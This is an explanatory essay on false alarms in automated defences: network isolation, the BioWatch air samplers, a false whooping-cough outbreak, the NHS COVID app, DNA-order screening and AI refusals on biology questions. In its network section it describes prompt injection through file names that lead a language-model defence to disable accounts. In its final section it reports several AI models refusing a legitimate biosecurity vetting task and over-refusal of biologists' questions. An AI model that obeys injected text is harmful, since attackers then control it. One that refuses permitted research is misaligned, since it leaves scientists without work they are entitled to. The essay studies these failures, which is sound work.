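Real detectors seem to produce mostly false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from what analysts in security centres said about their tools. The analysts traced many of these alarms to what the study calls benign triggers, where the system correctly spots something odd that has an innocent explanation, such as an administrator copying thousands of files at night to move them to a new server. A more accurate sensor would not remove such alarms, because the system would still lack the information that the files were being moved. The share of false alarms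 also does not measure how often automatic isolation goes wrong, since vendors usually set a higher threshold for acting than for raising an alarm.

Even with ten wrong isolations for each right one, automatic isolation still benefits the company if an attack that spreads would do more than ten times as much harm as wrongly isolating a computer. That is almost certainly true for an office laptop, where a mistake loses somebody an hour's work, but it may well be false for the server that runs a hospital's patient monitors. The same alarm can therefore justify automatic isolation on one machine and not on another.

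Suppose instead that an analyst must approve every isolation. The 110 alarms arrive about 13 minutes apart on average. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, one analyst on duty around the clock can handle them all, but alarms come at random, so some arrive close together and have to wait. The average wait is about 16 minutes by standard queueing formulas, so the decision comes about 26 minutes after the alarm. That is only slightly faster than the average intruder, and many decisions would come too late. A second analyst on duty cuts the wait to about a minute, which makes approval workable against an average attack but doubles the staff. Adding more analysts would not stop the intruder who needed 27 seconds, because the investigation alone takes ten minutes.

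The sums also assume that the analysts go on checking carefully when nine alarms in ten are false.

### The argument over approval

The best argument for removing human approval rests on speed and reversibility, and doesn't require machines to be wiser than people. If the decision time is 27 seconds, a person who has to notice the alarm, read it and decide adds only delay, so requiring approval lets fast attacks through. Isolation, unlike a missile launch, can also be undone. A laptop cut off by mistake can be reconnected, though its owner loses some work. TechTarget's conference report *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) raises a related problem, that companies will soon run thousands of AI agents. Nobody can approve everything they do, and a person who seems to be doing so is probably not reading the requests.

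However, isolated machines can't always be restored easily or without lasting harm. Reconnecting one laptop is easy, but reconnecting 5,000 on the same morning is a crisis, and if a surgeon loses access to a scan during an operation, restoring it doesn't undo the delay. An automatic system that is wrong about a whole class of machines will isolate all of them before anyone has read the first alarm. People make such mistakes too, but more slowly, which gives colleagues time to object.

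Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, suggested to CRN that automatic systems should handle known threats and leave new ones to people. Patriot's record fits this advice, since its computer sorted clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. But automatic systems can also do harm when the threat is known. McAfee's 2010 update targeted a known virus, yet it disabled computers by wrongly identifying a harmless Windows file as that virus. People also take longest to understand new threats, so leaving those threats to them slows the defence when it may most need speed.

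It may be better to decide which actions need a person's approval by what they could damage. A company can let the system isolate any ordinary laptop at once and have an analyst review the case within the hour. For servers that many people depend on, it can require approval or choose a milder automatic step, such as blocking only the suspicious connection. This lets some fast attacks on important servers through to avoid shutting those servers down by mistake, and the owners of a hospital server and a web shop may reasonably choose differently.

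### When attackers use the defence against its owners

The cases so far involve innocent events that look suspicious by accident, but an attacker can also trigger a defence deliberately. The simplest way, which is an old one, is to type the wrong password for somebody else's account until the system locks it. Similarly, an attacker who knows which signs make a defence cut off a computer can produce them on a machine the company cannot spare, so that the defence disconnects it.

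Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated this with antivirus software in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017). They extracted the byte patterns that four commercial products used to recognise malware, then planted those patterns in harmless data so that a virus scanner would treat its own user's data as an infection. The attacker never had to run any malware. A lower false-positive rate doesn't protect against this method, because the rate of one error in 100,000 in the worked example assumes that nobody is causing errors on purpose.

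Attackers can also manipulate defences that use language models. Such a model may read log entries, file names and emails to decide what happened, and an attacker can write some of that text. A file name could contain an instruction to ignore the file, or a false report that the finance director's account has been stolen. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Fooling a model that only drafts summaries for an analyst does limited harm, but if the model can disable accounts, an attacker who fools it can disable them too.

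Defensive systems can act on false information even when no attacker has supplied it. In April 2025 Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some customers' login tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in, when it should have recorded only information about them. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated warnings that those users' passwords might have been stolen. Administrators at many organisations reported that accounts had been locked, according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*. The automatic lockouts worked as intended, but on false information. An administrator who looked up a locked account would have found Microsoft's own warning that it was at risk, so a human check that relied on that warning would probably have upheld the lockout.

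A second check helps only if it draws on different evidence. Suppose the company in the worked example isolates a computer only when a separate test agrees, and that this test clears 99 of every 100 false alarms and confirms nine of every ten real attacks. Wrong isolations fall from 100 a day to one, and the company misses one attack. As with the two vanes on the 737 MAX, much of this gain disappears if one cause can corrupt both tests, for example because they share a log or an AI model.

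### One detector in many networks

The 100 wrong isolations a day are spread over many ordinary computers, and a company can plan for them. A change to the detector is much harder to plan for. Thousands of organisations buy the same product, and a retrained model that mistakes a common accounting program for an intruder would isolate accounting departments everywhere within minutes, though the error rate averaged over a year might hardly change. Banks that would normally cover for one another, or hospitals that would take each other's patients, could lose their computers at the same time.

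Vendors can release new detection models in stages, as they now do with other updates. Customers can also limit the defence's authority, as the redesign of MCAS did, by letting it isolate at most, say, 50 computers an hour unless a person approves more. The normal rate in the worked example is about five an hour, so the limit would rarely interfere, but it would stop a faulty model after 50 machines. However, a large attack or enough decoys could use up the limit, as they could a cap on a missile battery's interceptors.

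The people who have to step in at that point need computers that the defence has not cut off. In November 2025, Cloudflare's own access controls delayed its engineers in reaching the tools they needed. An automatic defence that can disable any account can lock out the staff who would switch it off. A company therefore needs a few emergency accounts that the defence cannot disable, although these are also the accounts an intruder would most like to steal.

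## False alarms in disease and bioweapon detection

Biological alarms usually leave people more time to check than missile or network alarms do. BioWatch, an American network of air samplers for detecting germ attacks, takes 12 to 36 hours to raise an alarm, and officials can then spend hours or days checking it. From 2003 to 2014 it raised 149 alarms, none of which came from an attack. In 2006 a New Hampshire hospital acted more quickly on the results of a rapid test for whooping cough and gave antibiotics to more than 2,000 people, though there was probably no outbreak.

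### From a filter to an alarm

The United States set up BioWatch after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in 2001 and killed five. President Bush announced the programme in 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had the first samplers running within 80 days. The fullest public account of how the samplers work is *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

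Each sampler draws air through a filter. Somebody collects the filter, usually once a day, and takes it to a public health laboratory. Technicians there use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. They begin with one test for each dangerous microbe on BioWatch's list. If a test is positive, they run several more for other stretches of the same microbe's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", the programme's name for an alarm. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, collection up to four and laboratory work up to eight.

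All 149 alarms came from the tests for two microbes, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia. Most came from the *Francisella* tests, and experts attributed them to a harmless relative that lives in the environment and shares some of its DNA. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common this relative was.

DHS did not count these alarms as false positives, because the DNA its tests targeted really was on the filter. *Evaluation of the BioWatch System* (2011), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council, rejected that view because nobody had released a weapon. Most of the alarms were misidentifications, like Patriot's classification of a Tornado jet as a missile. Others may have correctly identified a dangerous microbe that was present naturally, since several of these microbes also live in soil and water.

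The second round of tests missed the error because it was too similar to the first. It checked for more stretches of DNA, but it used the same filter, the same method and, until late 2011, tests from the same federal agency. A close relative of the target organism could match several of those stretches.

In 2011 BioWatch adopted a stricter limit on how many rounds of DNA copying a test could take to produce a positive result. It then introduced screening tests that targeted different DNA, and in December 2012 it added tests designed to distinguish harmful *Francisella* from harmless. There were no more alarms through 2014. GAO considered this consistent with the changes having worked, but noted that the yearly number of alarms had always varied widely for unexplained reasons. The stricter limit, however, makes the tests more likely to miss a small amount of a real weapon.

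BioWatch's error rate was low even before these repairs. If 600 samplers each produced one filter a day for 12 years, they produced about 2.6 million filters, or about 18,000 for every alarm. But every alarm was false, because there was no attack to detect.

### What officials did with the alarms

After a BioWatch alarm, a local committee of health officials and emergency services meets by telephone, and a national call with federal agencies usually follows one or two hours later. Participants consider known threats and may order more laboratory work, including growing the microbe to see whether it is alive and which antibiotics kill it. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, gathering further samples from the area and reports of illness can take another one to two days.

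In 2008, BioWatch samplers indicated tularemia in Denver on the day Barack Obama was due to accept the Democratic presidential nomination in an open-air stadium. Scientific American's *U.S. Bioterror Detection Program Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that officials tested more samples from the area, found nothing, and let the speech go ahead. As of mid-2012, according to the online encyclopedia WordDisk, a weak source, state and local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of a BioWatch alarm. This agrees with what officials told the 2011 committee about how they would act.

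Some local officials said they would probably not start mass treatment on an alarm alone, but would wait until people fell ill. This was understandable after so many false alarms, but waiting would lose the early warning that BioWatch exists to give. DHS had also given local officials little reason to trust it. At first it was reluctant to tell them where the samplers in their own cities were located. In 2005, samplers on the National Mall in Washington detected one of the listed microbes at a level short of a full alarm. Local officials heard about it four or five days later from another agency.

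DHS also did not know how well BioWatch would detect a real attack. BioWatch's stated aim was to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that DHS had never determined how sensitive the system had to be to do that. Testers could not release anthrax in a city, so they used harmless substitutes or worked in sealed chambers. GAO advised DHS to stop planning upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do. The 2011 committee had also found that the hurried launch left too little time for testing.

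DHS had tried to build a sampler that would test the air and report the result automatically every four to six hours. Health officials expected more false alarms from it because it would run more tests. BioWatch had averaged about 12 alarms a year. With six to eight tests a day and the same error rate per test, it would average 75 to 100. DHS officials also worried that hackers could plant false results or shut the samplers down. DHS cancelled the project in April 2014 because it concluded that the advantages did not justify the cost.

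BioWatch is still running. DHS has closed the office that used to manage it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), and the programme now belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, covering about a third of the population, and offers $35 million for work planned to run until July 2031. Workers still collect the filters by hand every day. *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026) suggests that the programme has survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for shutting down a flawed system that might one day detect an attack.

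### The whooping-cough scare at Dartmouth-Hitchcock

In March 2006 a laboratory worker at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire went to the staff clinic after coughing for three weeks. A PCR test for whooping cough (pertussis) came back positive. Over the next few weeks the hospital found 15 more people in the same laboratory with respiratory symptoms and positive or unclear results. It offered antibiotics and vaccination to everyone in its clinical laboratories. More cases still appeared elsewhere in the hospital, and in May it began screening all its staff.

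*Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis*, by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a hospital's response to a suspected pertussis outbreak that proved to be a false alarm. The hospital tested and treated 978 sick employees, almost a sixth of its staff, and kept them off work until their results came back negative. It also gave antibiotics to 1,311 contacts of suspected cases and vaccinated 4,524 employees. Lincoln Daily News (2007) reported that the hospital had to limit the number of patients it admitted.

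By June there were 134 suspected cases, but other tests gave almost no support for an outbreak.

| Test | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the bacterium from a swab (culture) | 192 | None grew |
| CDC's repeat PCR, looking for two stretches of DNA instead of one | 111 | One positive, 24 unclear |
| Antibodies in the blood | 39 | One positive, one borderline |

The symptoms did not fit whooping cough well either. A fifth of the people investigators interviewed as suspected cases had never had a cough, and the disease had not increased in the surrounding community.

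Of the 134 suspected cases, 98 rested on a positive or unclear PCR result. That is about one for every ten employees tested, so a test that wrongly flagged one uninfected person in ten could have produced all 98. Such a test would also have made the outbreak look bigger as the hospital tested more people. CDC still considered PCR important when a doctor already strongly suspected whooping cough. PCR is less reliable for screening everybody with a runny nose, because a much smaller share of them have the disease.

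Elizabeth Talbot, New Hampshire's deputy state epidemiologist, thought the hospital had acted appropriately. In *Lessons from 'the pertussis epidemic that wasn't'*, Talbot explained that officials have to choose a response before the test results are clear. Whooping cough can kill, and a culture takes 7 to 14 days. A culture also detects at most 56% of cases, so one negative result doesn't rule out the disease.

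Several negative cultures are much stronger evidence than one. If a culture detects only one real case in five, ten real cases would all test negative about 11% of the time, and 20 would do so about 1% of the time. The hospital could have had culture results from the staff who fell ill in March and early April before it extended screening to everyone in May. While it waited, it could have treated the first cases and their close contacts. CDC now recommends culturing samples from at least some patients early in a suspected outbreak.

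A second PCR test would have been quicker but harder to interpret. In a similar false outbreak at a Massachusetts children's hospital, three laboratories retested the same six samples, and only one sample tested positive at all three.

### The app that told people to stay at home

The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, was more automated than BioWatch or the hospital's screening. Phones used Bluetooth to record which other users had been close by. When a user reported a positive test, the app sent that person's close contacts an alert telling them to isolate, and no official reviewed it.

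In July 2021, as infections rose, the NHS COVID-19 app sent hundreds of thousands of alerts a week. So many people stayed at home that supermarkets, factories and transport companies complained of staff shortages, and newspapers called it a "pingdemic". *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* points out that users could lose up to ten days of work, affecting their income and well-being, even if the test result behind the alert was wrong.

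The NHS COVID-19 app estimated who had been exposed, and most people who are exposed do not catch the disease, so not every alert to an uninfected person was a false positive. The alerts did carry information. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* reports that users who had recently received one were more likely to test positive than those who had not.

That study estimates that the app's contact tracing prevented about a million infections (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. These figures come from a model, since nobody can observe the same epidemic without the app.

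According to an earlier estimate, the app prevented between 100,000 and 900,000 infections in its first months, when it sent 1.7 million alerts, or roughly one infection for every two to 17 alerts. Contacts had to isolate for 14 days until mid-December 2020, when the period fell to ten, so preventing each infection required at most about 26 to 240 days of isolation. By July 2021 many adults had been vaccinated, so preventing an infection was less likely to save a life, while a day of isolation was as much of a burden as before. The first-year totals therefore don't show that the July alerts justified the isolation they led to. In August 2021 the government let fully vaccinated contacts in England stop isolating and advised them to take a PCR test instead. By then a test took a day or two and could spare most of them the rest of the ten days.

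### Looking for every microbe at once

BioWatch's tests can find only the microbes on its list. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, air or a traveller's nasal swab, so it could detect a germ that nobody was looking for. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* argues that existing surveillance leaves countries poorly prepared for new or engineered germs, and that falling costs have made sequencing more practical.

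Interpreting the result is the difficult part. Todd Treangen, a computer scientist at Rice University, compares it to mixing 10,000 jigsaw puzzles of 10,000 pieces each and asking which box a single piece came from (*Rice computer scientists race ahead in pathogen-detection DARPA challenge*). Developers want AI to do this sorting. In September 2026 DHS opened a contest, with almost $1 million in prizes, for algorithms that can pick out "known, novel, and unknown" biological threats from harmless background in environmental samples (*Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge*, 2026). DHS named eight finalists in November (Newsroom America, 2026). DARPA ran a separate contest, which ended in July, for tools to work out whether a germ arose naturally, escaped from a laboratory or was engineered (*Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale*, 2026).

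An alarm would not trigger an evacuation automatically. Camden (2026) explains in *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* that entrants must give explainable results with confidence scores, to guide further analysis and the emergency response. A score could still mislead the people who receive it. An algorithm that reports *Francisella* DNA with 99% confidence may be right, but that does not make an attack 99% likely, and a tired official could easily confuse the two.

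Suppose a new network examines as many samples as BioWatch, about 219,000 a year, and its algorithm wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would raise about 22 false alarms a year. If a real attack happened once in 20 years and the network always detected it, only about one alarm in 440 would be real. Searching for unknown threats could cause even more false alarms, because city air and sewage contain many harmless microbes that scientists have never catalogued.

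The base rate is much higher for ordinary diseases than for bioweapon attacks. CIDRAP's *Airport air sampling captures COVID, influenza viruses* reports that researchers found both viruses in airport air and thought such sampling could complement wastewater testing. A positive result for influenza in winter is believable because the virus is common, and a false positive would do little harm if hospitals were merely warned. The same network could therefore track influenza reliably even if most of its bioweapon alarms were false.

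### How long a second test can take

If a second, independent test ruled out 99 of every 100 false alarms and confirmed 90 of every 100 real ones, the imagined network would produce a confirmed false alarm only once every four or five years. That would be an improvement, but about five in six confirmed alarms would still be false because attacks are rare. Before treating a whole city, officials would want further evidence, such as patients with matching symptoms or intelligence about an attacker.

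Two AI models that compare samples with the same database would not be independent, since one wrongly labelled microbe in it could cause errors in both. A contaminated sample would also give a false result no matter how many models analysed it. Using a fresh sample, a different laboratory and a different method protects against more of these errors than adding another model. An unknown germ has no ready-made second test, but a laboratory could use its genetic sequence to design a PCR test and look for it in new samples.

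Checking an alarm takes time, and how much harm the delay does depends on the disease. If infections with a new virus double every three days, waiting two days for a second test means about 60% more infections by the time officials act. Waiting ten days for a culture means about ten times as many. GAO reports that, for an illness that takes more than a week to cause symptoms, modelling showed similar outcomes whether detection took four hours or 36.

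Officials have less time to wait with anthrax, because they might have to get antibiotics to several million people within two or three days. Suppose that treating a million people needlessly would cause ten deaths from drug reactions, and that each day's delay in a real attack would cause 1,000 deaths. Treating at once would then save lives on average if the chance of a real attack were above about 1%. BioWatch's record of 149 false alarms and no real ones doesn't rule out a chance that high, because even if 2% of alarms were real, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 149. The case for waiting therefore depends on what officials can learn in the next few hours and whether people would still come for treatment after several false alarms.

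A city that can distribute antibiotics quickly can more safely wait for a second test, because fast distribution makes up for some of the delay. In a 2005 model by Wein and Craft that GAO cites, an anthrax attack killed more people when it was detected in two days and handing out medicine took ten than when it was detected in five days and handing out medicine took two. While the city waits, it can move supplies, open treatment centres and warn hospitals, all of which it can reverse if the test comes back negative.

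## Screening DNA orders and questions to AI models

BioWatch looks for germs after somebody has released them. Two other defences try to stop attackers while they are still gathering materials or knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and orders, and AI developers block some questions about biology. Almost everyone these checks stop is a legitimate scientist, and some are working on vaccines or diagnostic tests. The usual harm is a late order or a refused answer, which is far less serious than the deaths in Iraq or over Tehran. Nobody appears to have traced a death to either defence.

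### How a company checks an order

A laboratory can order a gene online by sending a company the gene's DNA sequence. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) gives a normal delivery time of 24 hours to about a week. Before making the DNA, many companies compare the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous microbes or toxins.

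In traditional screening, software finds the known sequence that most resembles the order, and if that sequence belongs to a harmful microbe, the company's own bioinformatics experts review the order, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. Some matches are ambiguous because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The same overlap set off most of BioWatch's alarms.

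SecureDNA, a free automated system, tries to remove the ambiguity in advance. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain that it cuts controlled sequences into short overlapping pieces and adds variants that would probably still work. It then deletes every piece that also occurs in a harmless sequence. If C is the set of controlled pieces, V the variants and S the pieces known to be safe, the system searches each order for exact matches to

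(C ∪ V) ∖ S

Encryption keeps the customer's order hidden from the people who run the database, and the database hidden from the customer.

Its developers ran more than 150,000 past orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China through the system.

| What the order contained | Share of orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 96% | Passed |
| A match also found in unregulated sequences | 2.6% | Passed |
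| A standard laboratory sequence that came from a regulated microbe or human virus | 0.45% | Passed |
| An unregulated human virus, or a harmless gene from a regulated microbe | 0.59% | Alert |
| A controlled or potential pandemic virus, a toxin, or a gene that makes a microbe more dangerous | 0.25% | Denied |
| A related virus or mutant missing from the public database | 0.02% | Denied by mistake |

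The mistakes came to 30 orders, or about one in 5,000. Baum and colleagues estimate that at current volumes the system would wrongly deny about four sequences a day worldwide. It would also stop about 50 orders a day that do contain controlled DNA but come from laboratories with a good reason to want it. As with BioWatch, the test can correctly identify the DNA when there is no threat. If one attacker a year placed an order, it would be one of nearly 20,000 denials each year.

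These are the developers' own figures. An independent comparison, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, describes a blind test by NIST, the US standards agency, in which every screening tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, because of how it worked or what it counted as a concern. But a test set doesn't show how often a tool would flag ordinary orders. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would stop about 200 a day worldwide, fifty times SecureDNA's estimate.

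### What a flag sets off

When an order is flagged, staff usually look into the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes how they confirm that the customer belongs to the institution named on the order, check sanctions lists, and look for publications or patents that would explain the purchase. They may also ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. Then someone decides whether to ship the order, reject it or ask for more documents.

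Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while screening its sequence costs 53 pence. Customer checks average 95 pence per order across all gene-length orders, which implies that companies flag about 1.3% of them. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many commenters on American guidance called manual review of false positives the greatest cost of screening. The burden is growing because DNA keeps getting cheaper and customers order more of it.

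Acelas and colleagues ran an experiment in which two experts vetted 41 researchers. Vetting took an average of 15.6 minutes and cost about $14 per customer. That time is short compared with a delivery time of several days, but it excludes any correspondence with the customer. If a scientist's biosafety office takes two weeks to write a letter, the scientist waits two weeks even if the company reads it quickly. The published costs measure staff time much better than they measure this wait.

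The delay is also longer for some people than others, because screeners rely on public records. A professor with a long list of papers passes quickly, while a student, a secretive start-up or a researcher at a university with a poor website gets more scrutiny. Acelas and colleagues warn that this could particularly affect scientists in poorer countries. Their experiment probably understates the problem, because it could include only people with a public record.

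SecureDNA's developers want the check to happen before a laboratory places an order. The laboratory's biosafety officer would approve the organisms the laboratory works with and issue a digital token that lets matching orders through screening. An influenza vaccine group could get approval for the 1918 virus once, then order the virus's genes without further delay. Using the token requires a security key or one-time password, and the officer is notified of each order that uses it. This helps established laboratories most, because someone working alone may have no biosafety officer to ask.

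### Why a stricter threshold stops more scientists

Screening can miss dangerous DNA orders too. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 companies shipped DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. AI-designed sequences have also escaped screening in tests, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that motivated actors could use biological AI tools to evade screening.

Flagging looser resemblances to dangerous sequences can catch unfamiliar threats, but it can also flag harmless genes that resemble dangerous ones more closely than those threats do. In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) removed whole families of toxins from a screener's reference list and then required the screener to keep its miss rate on those toxins below a guaranteed limit. A standard screener, which compares orders with known threats, could meet the guarantee only by flagging every harmless sequence in the test.

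Better evidence can ease the trade-off between missing toxins and flagging harmless orders. Hasan combined sequence similarity with two other signals, one of which was the scores that five language models gave a description of each order. When set to allow a 5% miss rate, the combined screener missed no toxins in the test, and in nine of ten toxin groups it flagged no harmless sequences. But the sample was too small to guarantee a miss rate below about 1.8%, and an attacker might lie in the description.

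Baum and colleagues argue that refusing all unfamiliar DNA, though simpler, would effectively ban much legitimate research. Biologists routinely order sequences that have never existed before, such as randomised stretches and artificial connectors between proteins.

### The rules in late 2026

The White House issued a new policy on DNA screening on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and run every order of 50 or more letters through a screener that NIST has verified. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

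The policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The new policy does not cover laboratories or companies without federal money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them.

Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Nearly all flagged customers are likely to be scientists, so agents will have to find the rare attacker among them unless NIST sets the threshold for reporting an order well above the threshold for flagging it. The penalties may also make universities cautious, because a violation can cost up to five years of federal funding and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed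 the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

Britain has relied on screening guidance since October 2024. When DSIT, a government department, and RAND Europe surveyed suppliers about the guidance, they promised that suppliers would face no adverse consequences for admitting to little or no screening. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU, but it was still a draft in July 2026. Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers at that point. Hopkins (2026) points out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them.

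### Questions to AI models

AI developers have to tell scientists from attackers with less information than DNA suppliers have. A vaccine designer, a student and an attacker could all type the same question about how a virus infects cells, and that question may be the only information the model has about them.

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that read the conversation and can stop an answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025, describes a two-layer version. A fast classifier flags material about biology, then a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer would give dangerous help and blocks it if so. The slower model runs on only a small share of conversations, but a working biologist's questions will reach it constantly.

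An average refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on biologists, because most people ask about other things. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers against chemical, biological and similar weapons raised refusals in its ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. If 2% of requests had concerned biology or chemistry and all the extra refusals had fallen on them, the classifiers would have blocked about one in five of those requests. The real share may have been much lower. Biologists need to know the refusal rate for legitimate questions in their field, ideally broken down by topic, because the risk of refusal differs greatly between questions about plant breeding and questions about dangerous viruses.

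Acelas and colleagues wanted to test whether language models could help DNA companies vet customers. They had to leave out OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 because these models frequently refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns, even though the task was meant to improve biosecurity. The refusals did little damage to the study, because five other models did the task and the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about as accurate as the human experts. They would have done more harm to a researcher who depended on one of the excluded models.

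That is one team's experience with models that are now more than a year old. Nobody seems to have measured how many vaccine or diagnostic projects such refusals have slowed, or by how much. Counting blocked messages would not measure the delay, because a person who is refused may rephrase the question and get an answer within a minute, or may give up on a useful idea.

### Access for vetted users

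Developers can base access on who is asking as well as on the question. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card announced a programme to give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. The developer checks who applicants are and why they need the model. A legitimate virologist goes through one check instead of facing repeated refusals.

Acelas and colleagues suggest that the checks they tested for DNA customers could also control access to AI models with biological capabilities. The best set-up, in which AI gathered the information and a person reviewed it, cost $1.18 per customer, so money need not be the main obstacle. The harder problem is that vetted access, like DNA screening, would favour well-documented researchers, even though a graduate student with no publications may need the model's help more than a professor does.

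Vetting also fails if an attacker steals an approved account or already works at an approved laboratory. SecureDNA limits the damage by approving only particular organisms and shipping only to the laboratory's registered address. An AI developer could similarly unlock only the topics an applicant needs, but the user can pass the model's answers to anyone.

### One miss against many delays

People who want strict screening argue that missing a dangerous order is far worse than delaying a harmless one. A delayed gene sets a laboratory back some days, whereas one missed order might start a pandemic. Covid-19 directly and indirectly killed more than 20 million people, by the figure Baum and colleagues use, and cost the American economy trillions of dollars. Supporters of screening add that a deliberate pandemic would almost certainly bring harsh restrictions on research, so scientists have their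 own reason to accept screening now. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening.

The comparison can be written out. Let N be the number of legitimate orders a year, f the share that screening stops, and R the average cost of stopping one, including staff time and lost research. Let P be the chance in a given year that somebody would start an outbreak with purchased DNA if nobody screened, s the share of such attacks that screening prevents, and H the harm one would do. Screening is worthwhile when

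P·s·H > N·f·R

SecureDNA's estimates imply about 20,000 orders a day, or 7.3 million a year. Stopping 0.27% of them means stopping about 20,000 a year, which would cost €20 million if each stopped order cost €1,000. Screening would then pay for itself if it prevented one €1 trillion pandemic every 50,000 years.

This makes basic screening look well worth its cost, but it doesn't justify every stricter threshold. If a stricter threshold stopped 5% of orders, it would cost about €345 million more a year, and it would have to prevent one more pandemic every 2,900 years to be worth it. If attackers could buy from a company that doesn't screen, the stricter threshold would prevent almost nothing, and scientists would still bear the cost.

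N, f and the staff costs within R are known roughly. The other values are mostly guesses. Nobody knows P, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that no credible and accessible pandemic virus is publicly known, so their case rests largely on future discoveries. Nobody knows s, because a deterred attacker leaves no record. Estimates of H range from a few poisonings to a global pandemic. The research delay within R is hard to value because some of the delayed work would reduce H. If screening slowed a vaccine, the harm could include deaths in a natural outbreak as well as delay.

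RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimated the costs and benefits of screening, including "research loss", the value of legitimate work that screening delays, changes, drives abroad or prevents. Even with that loss counted, compulsory screening across the EU had estimated net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year, with €6 of benefit for every €1 spent. The estimates were about €1.1 billion for screening tied to EU research grants and €193 million for voluntary guidance. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found a smaller return of about £3.50 for every £1.

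Given the ratio of six to one, compulsory screening would cost more than it saved if the expected harm avoided were less than a sixth of RAND's estimate. An error that large is quite possible when estimating the chance of a rare attack, though it could go in either direction. RAND did not fully quantify longer-term effects on innovation. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned the study, funds work to expand screening but also wants to keep the burden low. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists cheap, easy access for legitimate customers among the goals for 2030.

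Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University accepts that screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. Such spending lowers H in the formula for every attack, including those that screening misses.

### Old failures in a slower defence

The base rate of attackers is especially low among DNA customers. A reviewer could work at a DNA company for a whole career without seeing one, and would learn from experience that flagged customers are harmless. That lesson is hard to unlearn because it is nearly always correct.

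AI assistance could make approval even more automatic. In the best set-up that Acelas and colleagues tested, the person spent about 70 seconds reading the AI's report and deciding. They insist that people should still make the decision to ship, but they did not test whether those decisions were good. On one of the checks, one fabricated customer misled eight of the ten AI set-ups. A reviewer with 70 seconds and a tidy report would probably have been misled too, and would have had to look beyond the report to discover the fabrication.

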